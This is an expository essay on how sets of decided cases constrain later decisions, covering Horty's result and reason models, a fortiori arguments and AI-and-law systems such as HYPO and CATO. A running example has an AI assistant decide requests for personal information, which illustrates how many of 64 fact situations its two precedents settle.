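# Forced and permitted outcomes: what a set of decided examples settles and what it leaves open

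## Cases, factors and outcomes

In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, courts decide disputes partly by looking at precedents, which are earlier decisions that later courts must take into account. Lawyers call this doctrine stare decisis, Latin for standing by things decided. Judges built whole areas of law case by case in this way, including contract, trusts and tort (the law of civil wrongs). Many other institutions also treat their own past rulings as constraints, and developers of language models use worked examples to steer how a model behaves.

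New cases keep arriving that match no past decision exactly. The past decisions may still leave only one acceptable outcome for a new case, or they may permit either outcome and leave the choice to whoever decides it. Legal theorists and computer scientists have built formal models that distinguish these two situations precisely.

### Following, distinguishing, overruling

A past decision can matter as evidence, because competent judges thought hard about the same question and were probably right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* calls this theoretical authority. It contrasts this with the practical authority of common-law precedents, where the decision itself becomes part of the law. A later court must then respect the decision even if it believes the earlier court got the law wrong. A person who concludes that she judged badly last year,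 however, can change her mind without breaking a rule.

How tightly a precedent binds depends on which court is applying it. Higher courts bind the courts below them, so a US federal trial judge must follow the court of appeals for that circuit. Most appeal courts must also follow their own earlier decisions, but they can usually overrule them, which means ending a decision's binding force because it was wrong. Many courts require the earlier decision to be "clearly" or "plainly" wrong, not just mistaken. A lower court cannot overrule a higher court's decision.

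Every court can distinguish a precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about trusts. A trustee, who holds property for someone else's benefit, wrongfully gives it away. The recipient pays nothing but acts in good faith, unaware of the breach. The beneficiary sues, and the court rules that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust and without paying for it must give it back. A second case has all the same features, but this recipient has already used the property as security for a loan. The second court can follow the precedent and order the property returned, or it can distinguish the precedent by ruling that a recipient who has relied on the gift to her own disadvantage may keep it.

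The second court can narrow the old ruling only within two limits. The new ruling must keep every condition in the old one and add to them, and it must still give the old result on the old facts. The second court therefore cannot let the recipient keep the property merely because she acted in good faith, since the first recipient also acted in good faith and lost.

A court facing a binding precedent must either follow it or distinguish it. Theorists have had trouble explaining the second option. If a precedent lays down a rule, much as a statute does, then a lower court that distinguishes it is rewriting a higher court's rule, which is odd when it has no power to overrule that court. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond answers that a precedent records a judgment that, on the facts of one case, the reasons for one side outweighed the reasons for the other, and that it doesn't lay down a rule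 at all. Later courts must treat that judgment as correct, but a new fact can bring in a reason that the first court never weighed. One objection is that almost any two cases differ somehow, so a court that dislikes a precedent will always find a difference. Lamond's defenders reply that the difference has to supply a better argument against the old result than the old facts did. Whether anyone can make such comparisons reliably is disputed, and the legal theorist Larry Alexander thinks that in general nobody can.

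Courts can also avoid a precedent less openly, by reinterpreting it. Suppose the trustee in the first case had given away a house, the trustee in the later case gives away a painting, and the later court says the first ruling applied only to land. The later court is treating a fact that the new case lacks as essential to the old ruling, although the first court's reasons never mentioned it. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, calls this "restrictive reinterpretation" and argues that it is better seen as a constrained kind of overruling than as distinguishing. That seems right in this example, because the later court has narrowed the old decision without finding anything new to weigh.

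### From HYPO to Horty

Computer scientists began studying precedent because they wanted a program to argue like a lawyer. This was difficult because many legal questions have no clear rule to program. Prakken (2025), in *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications*, explains that there are often only tentative reasons for and against a conclusion, and judges weigh them case by case.

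HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed in the second half of the 1980s, dealt with US trade-secret law, where a company (the plaintiff) typically complains that a competitor (the defendant) has misused its confidential information. The program held 33 past cases and compared them along 13 dimensions. One dimension was the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff had disclosed the secret, with more disclosures helping the defendant. Another was the plaintiff's security measures, which ranged from minimal ones to restrictions on where its own employees could go. Stronger measures helped the plaintiff.

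Given a new dispute, HYPO produced an argument in three moves. In Prakken's example, the plaintiff first cites Bryce, an earlier case won by the plaintiff, because in both cases the owner took security measures and the defendant knew the information was confidential. In the second move, the defendant answers that the Bryce defendant had also agreed not to disclose the secret and had sold an identical product, while in the present case a competitor could work out the information by taking the product apart. The defendant also cites Robinson, which the defendant won after the plaintiff had revealed information during negotiations. In the third move, the plaintiff distinguishes Robinson because in the present case there were security measures and the defendant knew the information was confidential.

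In the 1990s, Ashley and his student Vincent Aleven built CATO to teach law students which differences between two cases are worth raising. It replaced dimensions with 26 factors, each simply present or absent, and covered 148 cases. This made cases much easier to compare, since each became a short list of factors and the differences could be read off the lists. But somebody has to decide beforehand how many outsiders are too many, whereas in HYPO the parties could still argue about it.

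Both programs were good at finding arguments for each side, but neither was built to establish whether one side *had* to win. The philosopher John Horty took up that question. In 2004 he defended, against objections from Alexander, the view that a precedent controls exactly those later cases that are at least as strong for the winning side as the precedent was, and he borrowed a definition of "at least as strong" from AI and law. In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, Horty (2011) began by observing that law students learn to argue from precedent early and without much trouble, yet the logic behind such arguments had proved hard to state clearly. His proposal took into account the reason a court offers for its decision as well as the facts and the result.

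The following year, *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, by Horty and the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon, connected that proposal to the work descending from HYPO. Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) proved that two models of precedent that look quite different are equivalent. Horty's 2025 book develops the whole account. On this account, courts gradually build a shared ranking of reasons, and a later court is free to decide as it likes so long as it respects the ranking so far. Horty also applies the account outside the courtroom, to words with fuzzy boundaries and to making exceptions to general rules.

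HYPO produced arguments for both sides of a case. Later theories of constraint take the past decisions and a new case, and determine whether those decisions already fix the outcome.

### The vocabulary

The formal models need only a few terms.

An *outcome* is one of the two ways a case can be decided. In court, these are judgment for the plaintiff and judgment for the defendant.

A *factor* is a feature that is either present or absent and always favors the same outcome. A *dimension* is a feature with ordered values, such as age or the number of outsiders who know a secret, where moving in one direction favors one outcome and moving in the opposite direction favors the other.

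A *fact situation* is a description of a case before anyone decides it. It consists of the set of factors present or, when cases are described by dimensions, a value on each dimension.

A *precedent* consists of a fact situation, its outcome and, in some models, the reason for that outcome. The reason is a set of factors that are present in the case and favor the winning side. It can contain just one factor, even when several favored that side.

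A *case base* is a finite set of precedents. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) defines it as a set of decided cases.

Mullins writes a precedent as a triple ⟨X, R, s⟩, where X is the fact situation, R the reason and s the outcome. In Mullins's example, an airline refuses to let a passenger bring his pet crocodile on board, and he sues for discrimination. One factor favors the passenger (the animal was on a leash or in a cage) and one favors the airline (the animal posed a safety or hygiene risk). The court finds for the airline because of the risk, so X contains both factors, R contains only the risk, and s is judgment for the airline. Later another passenger sues because the airline turned away her dog, which was also restrained and also posed a risk, but is an assistance animal. In Horty's model, the court may find for her because the dog assists her,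 but not merely because it was restrained, since the first court already decided that the risk outweighed the restraint.

All of this takes the list of factors as given, but real cases don't come with one. Judges rarely mention factors in the technical sense, as Horty and Bench-Capon concede in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, so an analyst has to extract them from the decisions. Legal treatises helped in the case of trade secrets. The analyst still has to use a lot of judgment, starting with how broadly to describe the facts. In a famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and won against the manufacturer although she had no contract with it. The relevant fact could be that the manufacturer had made a drink, something people consume, or an article that can injure if carelessly made. All of these descriptions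 are true, but each would make the decision apply to a different range of later cases.

For the same reason, one learns very little from counting factors. An analyst can record the same facts as one factor or as three, and one strong factor may outweigh several weak ones. The formal models do not depend on which side has more factors.

The requirement that a factor always favor the same side looks more vulnerable. Suppose hot weather is a reason to go jogging and wet weather a reason not to, but someone enjoys running in warm rain. Rain then seems to favor jogging when it's hot. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* replies that the two facts can yield three factors (hot, wet, and hot-and-wet), with the combination favoring a run. This preserves the assumption for any interaction the analyst notices, but it also lengthens the list of factors, and each new factor doubles the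 number of possible fact situations. CATO's 26 factors allow 2^26 of them, about 67 million. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) notes that with so many possible descriptions, it is all too easy to find a factor that distinguishes an unwelcome precedent.

### An assistant and 64 requests

A smaller example makes it possible to check every fact situation. An AI assistant receives requests for personal information about a named person, and each request has two possible outcomes, "help" and "decline". Six factors matter, three favoring each outcome.

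| Factor | What it means | Favors |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | The person is a public figure | help |
| p2 | The information is already published | help |
| p3 | The asker states a journalistic purpose | help |
| d1 | The information concerns family life | decline |
| d2 | The information reveals where the person lives | decline |
| d3 | The asker is hostile | decline |

Each of the six factors is either present or absent, so there are 2⁶ = 64 fact situations. They range from a request with no factors to one with all six, in which a hostile, self-described journalist wants a politician's family address that is already published.

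One could object that p1 in the table should perhaps count against helping when the asker is hostile, because fame attracts stalkers. As with the jogger, anyone who thinks the combination matters can add a factor for it, which raises the number of fact situations from 64 to 128. The six factors above do not include one.

The assistant's case base holds two precedents.

In Precedent A, someone asks about a senator's divorce, which the newspapers have already covered. The senator is a public figure (p1), the information is published (p2), and it concerns family life (d1). The asker claims no journalistic purpose and shows no hostility, and the answer would not reveal where the senator lives. The outcome is "help", and the reason is p1. The fact situation also includes p2, but the reason does not.

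In Precedent B, someone who is plainly furious with a well-known actor asks for the actor's home address, which has never been published. The actor is again a public figure (p1), the information reveals where the actor lives (d2), and the asker is hostile (d3). This time the outcome is "decline", and the reason is d2 alone, although d3 is also recorded as a factor in the case.

In the notation of triples, the case base looks like this:

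- A = ⟨{p1, p2, d1}, {p1}, help⟩
- B = ⟨{p1, d2, d3}, {d2}, decline⟩

Suppose a journalist now asks where a senator lives, or a polite stranger asks about the family of someone who is not a public figure. The assistant has only these two decisions to go on. How many of the 64 fact situations do they settle?

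## A fortiori reasoning: when one decided case settles another

Suppose someone asks the assistant about the senator's divorce again. This time the asker is a reporter with a journalistic purpose, and nothing else has changed. The assistant helped the first asker, so it should help the reporter too, because the only new fact is a further reason to help. Lawyers call this arguing *a fortiori*, Latin for "from the stronger". For any outcome s, the argument runs:

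1. Someone decided the old case for s.
2. Every difference between the old case and the new one leaves the new one at least as strong for s.
3. If a case was strong enough to get s, any case at least as strong for s should get s too.
4. So the new case should get s.

The assistant weighed a senator's fame against the privacy of a marriage when it decided Precedent A, and the argument relies only on the result. It therefore needs no numerical weights, but it also settles rather few cases.

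### Scales and thresholds

The simplest a fortiori arguments compare two things on a single scale. Duarte d'Almeida (2017), in *Arguing a fortiori*, starts from a remark about a friend: "He does not touch cider; he will certainly refuse whisky." The speaker assumes, without saying so, that the friend refuses drinks because of their alcohol, that he refuses any drink at or above a certain strength, that cider reaches that strength, and that whisky is stronger than cider. If he avoids cider because he dislikes apples, it does not follow that he will refuse whisky.

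The speaker doesn't need to know how strong whisky is, or at what strength the friend starts refusing. Duarte d'Almeida thinks this is the main use of such arguments. A court can rely on one when it doesn't know where a legal threshold lies, or doesn't want to commit later courts to an exact line. One English court reasoned that if copying a list of the employer's customers breaches an employee's duty of good faith, so does taking the whole card index. The court didn't have to say how much harm an employee may do before breaching the duty.

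A fortiori reasoning can also show that a weaker reason is not enough because a stronger one was not. An Irish court held that a criminal charge is not enough by itself to justify revoking a prisoner's temporary release. In a later case, the police had arrested and investigated a prisoner but never charged him, and the court concluded that the arrest and investigation couldn't be enough either.

An a fortiori argument carries over only the outcome of the decided case. In an English inheritance dispute, a widow's lawyer argued that £350,000 would have been a proper award if the marriage had ended in divorce, so £450,000 was proper a fortiori when it ended in death. The Court of Appeal rejected this. Duarte d'Almeida explains that the argument could at best have given her the same amount as a divorced wife, and that she needed a separate argument for the extra £100,000.

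Philosophers disagree about whether a fortiori arguments are logically valid. Fabião (2023) denies it in *On A Fortiori Arguments* and discusses a ruling of the Portuguese Constitutional Court. The law forbade citizens to sign in support of two candidacies for the same municipal body. One citizen had signed for one candidacy while standing in another. No provision mentioned this, but the court held that the law must forbid it a fortiori. The ruling relies on an unstated comparison: standing for one political program while endorsing another undermines a commitment even more than endorsing both. It also needs what Fabião calls a "hereditary proposition", which extends the prohibition from signing for two candidacies to signing for one while standing in another. Duarte d'Almeida calls a fortiori arguments valid, but he means the version with every premise written out. The two therefore disagree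 less than it seems, and on either view a critic of the ruling should attack the comparison.

### The strength order

Most legal disputes involve several considerations, with no agreed way to add them up on one scale. Horty's *result model* avoids this problem by requiring the new case to be at least as strong for the winning side, in every respect, as the decided one. Van Woerkom's doctoral thesis, *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2025), gives the intuition for factors. If the reasons for one side outweighed the reasons against it in a decided case, that side should also win any new case that keeps all the reasons for it and adds none against it.

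To make this exact, fix an outcome s. For a fact situation X, let For(X) be the factors in X that favor s, and Against(X) the factors in X that favor the opposite outcome. Then Y is *at least as strong for s* as X when

For(X) ⊆ For(Y) and Against(Y) ⊆ Against(X).

This relation is the *strength order* for s. A case base *forces* s for a new fact situation Y when it contains a precedent with outcome s and a fact situation X such that Y is at least as strong for s as X. That is, Y has every factor for s that X has, and no factor against s that X lacks. The result model does not use the reason recorded with a precedent.

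With dimensions, the new case must be at least as favorable to s as the decided case on every dimension. van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, an article that shares its main title with the thesis, illustrate this with judgments about whether an offender is likely to reoffend. They use two dimensions, age and number of prior offenses, and assume that youth and prior offenses both point toward high risk. If a decision-maker has labeled a 30-year-old with 5 prior offenses high-risk, that decision forces the same label for a 24-year-old with 10.

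The precedent does not force an outcome for a 31-year-old with 20 prior offenses. One extra year of age makes the case for high risk weaker in one respect, and the model has no rule for how many extra offenses would offset it. Most people would probably call the 31-year-old high-risk anyway, but they would be relying on a view about how age and offenses trade off, which the precedent doesn't contain.

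An outcome that is forced stays forced when decisions are added to the case base. If Precedent A forces "help" for some request, it will still do so after the assistant has decided a thousand other requests. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove this in one line, since a single precedent is enough to force an outcome. If the case base stays consistent as it grows, no precedent will force "decline" for the same request.

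An inconsistent precedent also leaves the outcomes that were already forced in place, but it can force the opposite outcome as well. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example from trade-secret law. One plaintiff took security measures and won, although it had disclosed the secret to outsiders and competitors could reverse-engineer the product. A second plaintiff also took security measures, disclosed nothing and was deceived by the defendant, but lost even though its product was no easier to reverse-engineer. If a new case involves security measures, deception, disclosure and a product that can be reverse-engineered, the first decision forces judgment for the plaintiff and the second forces judgment for the defendant.

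Sometimes the facts of the new case are incomplete. For example, the assistant may not know whether an asker is hostile. Van Woerkom handles this by separating factors that are absent from factors whose status is unknown. In a new case, an unknown factor for the winning side counts as absent, and an unknown factor against it counts as present. Precedent A therefore doesn't force "help" for a question about the senator's divorce until the assistant knows that the asker isn't hostile. This caution ensures that if partial information forces an outcome, filling in the missing facts can't undo it.

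### The reach of one precedent

When cases are described by factors, one can calculate exactly how many fact situations a precedent settles. Suppose the precedent has a factors for the winning side and b factors against it, and the full list contains n factors against that side. The precedent settles a new fact situation exactly when the situation contains all a of the winning factors and none of the n − b opposing factors that the precedent lacked. All other factors may be present or absent.

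The precedent therefore fixes a + n − b factors. Each fixed factor cuts the number of qualifying situations in half, so the precedent forces an outcome for this share of all fact situations:

2^−(a + n − b)

For Precedent A, a = 2, b = 1 and n = 3, which gives 2^−4, or one sixteenth of the 64 situations. Precedent B has the same values.

| Precedent | Forces | Must be present | Must be absent | Either way | Situations |
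|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | help | p1, p2 | d2, d3 | p3, d1 | 4 |
| B | decline | d2, d3 | p2, p3 | p1, d1 | 4 |

The two groups can't overlap, because A settles only requests that do not reveal where the person lives, and B settles only requests that do. Together they settle 8 of the 64 fact situations.

The journalist who asks where a senator lives is not among the eight, whether or not someone has already published the address. Precedent A doesn't settle her request because answering it would reveal an address, which the question about the divorce didn't. B doesn't settle it because she isn't hostile and has a journalistic purpose that the furious asker lacked. The polite stranger's question about the family of someone who isn't a public figure is not among the eight either, because it has neither of the factors that favored helping in A and neither of those that favored declining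 in B.

The formula implies that a precedent settles more situations when the winning side had fewer factors in its favor and more against it. Suppose the assistant had once helped with a request where the person's fame was the only factor for helping and all three factors for declining were present. That decision would force "help" in 32 of the 64 possible situations. If it had instead helped with a request that had all three factors for helping and none against, the decision would settle only exact repeats of itself. If the first decision was a mistake, the mistake would carry over to all the other situations it settles.

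A precedent tends to settle a smaller share of possible situations as the list of factors grows. Suppose the list has 26 factors, the number in CATO, with 13 favoring each side. A precedent with three factors for the winner and two against forces the outcome only in situations that have those three factors and none of the loser's other 11. With these 14 factors fixed, the precedent forces an outcome in 4,096 of about 67 million situations, or one in 16,384.

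### Stronger is different from similar

A precedent forces the same outcome in a new case if the new case is at least as strong for that outcome, even when the two cases are not very similar. A reporter's question about the senator's published salary, which has nothing to do with family life, differs from Precedent A in two factors, yet A forces "help" because both differences favor helping. A hostile asker's question about the senator's divorce differs from A in only one factor, but A does not force an outcome for it. In the risk example, the precedent settles the case of a 19-year-old with 40 prior offenses, which is very different from it, but not the almost identical case of a 31-year-old with 5.

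A program that predicts outcomes from similarity would look for the nearest past cases and copy their outcome, perhaps by majority vote. It could answer nearly every new case, but each added case might change the answer. Van Woerkom points out that one could also use the result model as a classifier, but that its purpose is to state a constraint that any method of weighing reasons should respect, whether a judge, a committee or a neural network does the weighing.

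A lawyer who argues by analogy says that two cases are alike in the respects that matter. Unlike a lawyer who argues a fortiori, she doesn't have to show that the new case is at least as strong as the decided one. According to Duarte d'Almeida, she also doesn't need to state a general rule that picks out the relevant common features, whereas an a fortiori argument needs a specified scale. Analogy therefore covers more cases, but it also leaves more room to reply that the cases are not alike.

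### How the argument can fail

The claim that the old case was decided for s usually rests on authority. A later court accepts the earlier ruling because it has to, or because doing so promotes equal treatment and predictability. The parties may also agree about the old case. The claim fails if a higher court has since overruled the decision, or if the record of the facts is wrong.

A fortiori reasoning can also fail when the outcomes are not decisions, because one person's behavior gives nobody else a reason to behave the same way. Van Woerkom and colleagues used 5,873 records of people scored by COMPAS, a commercial program widely used in the United States to assess the risk of reoffending. They treated each record as a precedent whose outcome was whether the person actually reoffended within two years. Only 8% of the records were consistent, meaning that no other record forced the opposite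 outcome. The record of one 49-year-old woman, who had no prior offenses but did reoffend, forced the outcome "reoffends" for 2,296 people who did not reoffend.

The researchers then kept only age and prior offenses, and replaced what people did with the label that a simple risk rule would give them. The rule assigned high risk to everyone aged 18 to 20, to those aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and to anyone with more than three. Every record became consistent, which was guaranteed because the rule never becomes more lenient when a person is younger or has more offenses. Still, the contrast shows that the model suits judgments about people much better than facts about what they go on to do.

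An a fortiori argument depends on choosing the right scale and ranking the cases correctly on it. Duarte d'Almeida describes an insurance dispute over a wooden ship that carried gasoline. An appeal judge reasoned that the gasoline added less fire risk than it would have on an iron ship, because a serious fire would destroy the wooden ship long before the flames reached the cargo. It had seemed obvious that if gasoline adds a substantial fire risk to an iron ship, it must do so a fortiori to a wooden one. That argument ranked the ships by how dangerous they were instead of by how much danger the cargo added.

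The comparison can also go wrong if the list of factors is too coarse. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* notes that an analyst may need to record only that someone left her job, or may need to separate resignation from other ways of leaving. If the difference matters and the list omits it, two cases will look equally strong when they are not.

Finally, a stronger case may not deserve the same outcome. There may be a good reason to make an exception, so Duarte d'Almeida allows for "defeating considerations" in the general premise. Some rules also don't follow a scale. In *The Merchant of Venice*, Shylock's contract entitles him to a pound of flesh, and Portia warns him that he will die if he cuts even slightly more or less. Duarte d'Almeida remarks that this could have been the law. In actual law, too, a state's power to do the more serious thing doesn't always include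 the power to do the milder one. The European Court of Human Rights has pointed out that the European Convention on Human Rights permitted the death penalty under certain conditions, yet prohibited even a brief unlawful detention.

### When factors interact

The strength order compares cases one factor at a time. If a factor favors declining, adding it strengthens the argument for declining, whatever else is true. Van Woerkom and colleagues call this an independence assumption and warn that where it is false, the model may impose constraints it shouldn't.

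Their illustration adapts the jogging example from Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor (1998). Rain and heat are each a reason to stay home, but together they may be a reason to go running. Suppose a runner stayed home on a hot, dry day. Under the result model, a hot, rainy day gives her the same reason to stay home plus another, so the earlier decision forces her to stay home again. But she likes running in warm rain, and going out would not contradict any of her earlier decisions.

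Requests for personal information can behave in the same way. Suppose the assistant's list has two more factors that favor declining, that the information is medical and that the person it concerns cannot give consent. The assistant once declined to share a neighbor's medical history, a case where only the first factor applied. Now a bystander asks which drugs an unconscious man is allergic to, and the assistant has his records. Both factors apply, so the model forces "decline". But together they suggest an emergency, in which the man would almost certainly want the assistant to answer.

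The obvious repair is to treat the combination as a separate factor, as *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* does for jogging. The bystander's request then has a factor for helping that the neighbor's case lacked, so the old decision no longer forces the outcome. This removes the bad constraint but doesn't force "help", so the assistant still has to decide.

The new factor may also be the wrong one. A gossip columnist who asks about an unconscious celebrity's diagnosis presents the same combination, but there it is no reason to help. The bystander's case is different because someone needs the information to treat the patient. The factors seemed to interact because the list left out this fact, so "needed for treatment" would be a better factor. The jogging example has no such missing fact, because warm rain is just warmth and rain together.

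Van Woerkom and colleagues found the same problem in a large set of invented claims for a welfare benefit that helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital had to be less than 50 units away for an in-patient and at least 50 for an out-patient. Greater distance counts against in-patient claims and in favor of out-patient claims, but the model allows only one direction. Two statistical methods for choosing that direction gave different results, with 71.1% of claims consistent under one and 48.5% under the other. In a smaller version with only age, sex, patient type and distance, no valid claim was consistent, because a single refusal forced a refusal for all of them.

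The researchers then removed sex, patient type and distance from both the full set and the eligibility rule. All 96,348 remaining claims were consistent. This supports the diagnosis, but an official handling real claims couldn't drop the distance condition. She could merge patient type and distance into one factor, "the hospital is at the right distance for this kind of patient", which always favors the claim. But to write that factor, she must already know the rule about distance, so she could learn little more about it from precedents.

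An analyst who doesn't know the rule can decline to rank the values of a dimension. A precedent about a claimant 30 units from the hospital then applies only to claimants at exactly 30 units. This prevents the false comparison, but it also means that every precedent settles fewer cases. If the analyst ranks no values on any dimension, each precedent settles only identical cases.

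## What a stated reason adds

Larry Alexander, who coined the name "result model" in 1989, is the theorist most associated with the complaint that a fortiori reasoning alone makes precedent far too weak. Almost every later case has some new feature that favors the side that lost the earlier one, so a court that wants to decide differently is nearly always free to.

The figures so far bear him out, since the assistant's two precedents settle only 8 of 64 fact situations.

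Courts usually explain their decisions, and in Horty's *reason model* the explanation binds later courts as well as the outcome. *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* (Prakken 2021) gives an example from trade-secret law. A plaintiff had taken security measures, and the defendant obtained the secret by deceiving the plaintiff. The plaintiff won, although it had disclosed the secret to outsiders and the information was available elsewhere. Suppose a second plaintiff was also deceived but took no security measures. Under the result model, the second defendant can escape the precedent on that ground alone. Under the reason model, if the first court gave deception as its whole reason, then it judged that deception alone outweighs the disclosure and the availability elsewhere, and the second plaintiff must also win unless the new case contains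 a further factor favoring the defendant.

### From a reason to a ranking

A court that decides fact situation X for outcome s on the reason R judges that R outweighs all the opposing factors in the case taken together. R must then also outweigh any smaller selection of those factors, and adding more factors for s to R can only help. So the decision ranks a set P of factors for s above a set Q of opposing factors whenever

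R ⊆ P and Q ⊆ Against(X).

In Precedent A, the assistant ranked {p1} above {d1} because it judged that the senator's fame outweighed the privacy of family life. That ranking also places {p1, p3} above {d1}. The assistant did not compare fame with hostility, or with revealing where someone lives, because neither was present. In Precedent B, it ranked {d2} above {p1}.

A new decision must not contradict this ranking. Two decisions contradict each other if one ranks a set P above a set Q and the other ranks Q above P. A case base that contains such a pair is inconsistent, because it would force both outcomes for a request that contained only the reasons in P and Q.

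Suppose a polite stranger asks for a senator's home address, which is already published (p1, p2 and d2). If the assistant helps because the senator is famous, it ranks {p1} above {d2} and contradicts Precedent B. If it helps because the address is published, it ranks {p2} above {d2}, which neither precedent rules out. It may also decline, so the precedents permit either outcome but not every reason for helping.

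A consistent case base forces an outcome when *every* available reason for the opposite outcome would create a contradiction. If the opposite side has no factors in the case, the empty set can serve as its reason under Prakken's definitions.

### A simpler test

Checking every possible reason would be tedious, but Prakken proves that it is unnecessary. A consistent case base forces s for a new fact situation Y exactly when it contains a precedent ⟨X, R, s⟩ such that

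R ⊆ Y and Against(Y) ⊆ Against(X).

In words, the precedent's reason is present in the new case, and the new case has no opposing factor that the precedent lacked.

The test is sufficient. Suppose a precedent passes it and someone still decides Y for the other side, based on some reason R′. She thereby ranks R′ above every set of factors favoring s in Y, including R. But R′ consists of opposing factors that were in the precedent, so the first court ranked R above R′, and she contradicts the precedent whichever R′ she picks.

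The test is also necessary. Suppose no precedent passes it, and the decision-maker decides against s, citing all the opposing factors in Y as her reason. This is the most cautious reason she can give, because it claims only that all those factors together were enough. She would contradict a precedent for s only if its reason were present in Y and its court had held that this reason outweighed all the opposing factors in Y. Such a precedent would pass the test, so by assumption there is none. Precedents on her own side can't contradict her, so she is free to decide against s.

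The test is the same as the result model's, except that the new case needs the factors in the precedent's *reason* instead of every factor that favored the winner. One can therefore delete from each precedent the winner's factors that the reason leaves out, keep all the loser's factors, and apply the result model to what remains. Precedent A then binds as if the assistant had helped with a request whose only factors were p1 and d1, and precedent B binds as if the only factors had been p1 and d2.

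*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) uses the same trimming to translate case bases into the logic of classifiers, functions that assign an outcome to every fact situation. These classifiers can also return a third value, for situations where either outcome would be consistent. The paper proves that a case base is consistent exactly when some classifier gives every trimmed precedent its recorded outcome and never changes an outcome when a case becomes stronger for that outcome.

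*A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* is motivated partly by the need to go beyond a fortiori reasoning. Trimming suggests that the reason model doesn't do this for forced outcomes. The reasoning is still a fortiori, but it starts from a shorter description of the old case.

The earlier formula now uses r, the number of factors in the reason, instead of a, the number of factors for the winning side. A precedent therefore fixes r + n − b factors. For Precedent A this is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, so A settles one eighth of the 64 situations. B has the same values, so it also settles one eighth, and the two groups of situations still can't overlap.

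| Precedent | Forces | Must be present | Must be absent | Either way | Situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | help | p1 | d2, d3 | p2, p3, d1 | 8 |
| B | decline | d2 | p2, p3 | p1, d1, d3 | 8 |

When stated reasons count, the two precedents settle 16 of the 64 situations, twice as many as under the result model. One of the additions is a polite request for an actor's unpublished home address. B did not settle it under the result model because the asker in B was furious and this one isn't. But the address was the assistant's only stated reason for declining in B, so the asker's politeness makes no difference.

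### How far this answers Alexander

Under the result model, a losing party can distinguish a case by pointing to a missing winning-side factor or to a new factor in its own favor. Under the reason model, it can still use any new factor, but it can no longer rely on the absence of a winning-side factor that the first court left out of its reason. Alexander's complaint was mainly about new factors, so the reason model answers it only in part.

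When the list of factors is long, a precedent's reach is limited mainly by the opposing factors that were absent from it. Take the earlier example of 26 factors, 13 on each side, and a precedent with three factors for the winner and two against. If the court's reason contains only one of the winner's three factors, the precedent settles one situation in 4,096, compared with one in 16,384 under the result model. That is four times as many, but still very few. To be settled, a situation must contain the factor in the reason and none of the 11 opposing factors that were absent from the precedent. The court could not have removed any of those 11 restrictions by choosing a different reason.

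A defender of the model can say that this is right. The first court never weighed those 11 factors, so it could hardly have decided how much they matter. The later court also can't distinguish arbitrarily, because it needs a listed factor that favors the right side, and its own decision will bind later courts. I find this persuasive as a defense of *letting* courts distinguish, but anyone who makes it concedes Alexander's point about how often they can.

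### Strict rules, softer rules and no rules

Alexander would instead treat the reason as the condition of a strict rule. On that view, the rule from Precedent A is that the assistant helps whenever the person is a public figure. A later court must apply this rule whenever its condition holds, unless it has the power to overrule the earlier decision and does so.

This settles far more situations. Half of the 64 involve a public figure, so A's rule alone covers 32, four times as many as A settles in the reason model. But it also covers the furious stranger who wanted the actor's home address, because the actor is a public figure. If the assistant had followed A as a strict rule, it would have had to hand over the address, and Precedent B could never have arisen. If both rules are put in force anyway, they give a single answer in 32 situations and contradict each other in 16, and neither applies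 in the remaining 16.

| How the precedents bind | A covers | B covers | Settled without contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result model | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Reason model | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Strict rules | 32 | 32 | 32, with 16 more in conflict |

Strict rules cover more cases because they forbid courts to distinguish precedents. Alexander and Sherwin, in *Los jueces como creadores de reglas* ("Judges as makers of rules"), discuss precedent among courts of equal rank and add that a hierarchy of courts gives further reasons to treat precedents as binding.

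Legal practice gives the rule view some support. Lawyers seem to be looking for a rule when they separate the *ratio decidendi* of a case, the proposition of law that binds later courts, from *obiter dicta*, the other remarks in the judgment, which don't. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that courts rarely identify the ratio in their judgments, and that even when they do formulate it, later courts needn't treat the wording as binding. According to the entry, this isn't decisive, because lawyers have to interpret statutes as well, so loose wording may only mean that precedents create vaguer rules than statutes do.

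Distinguishing is harder for the rule view to explain. The view could treat it as a limited power to amend earlier rules, much like the power later courts sometimes have to overrule. But common lawyers don't think of distinguishing and overruling as parallel, and it is unclear why anyone would design a power to amend rules only by narrowing them, and only in ways that preserve the earlier case's result.

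The reason model offers an explanation for those limits. Suppose the assistant starts with the rule "help if the person is a public figure". When the furious stranger asks for the actor's address, the assistant can narrow the rule by adding "unless the answer reveals where the person lives", because the narrowed rule still gives the old result in Precedent A. It could not add "unless the information concerns family life", because A concerned family life and the assistant helped. In terms of reasons, that exception would rank {d1} above {p1}, which A rules out. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* proves that narrowing rules within the traditional limits always permits the same decisions as respecting the ranking of reasons. Horty prefers to describe courts as ranking reasons instead of creating and modifying rules.

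Lamond and Horty both start from reasons. Lamond does without rules, but *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* keeps them and makes them *defeasible*, meaning that a stronger consideration can defeat a rule even when its condition holds. Each rule's condition is a reason, and the ranking of reasons determines which rule prevails.

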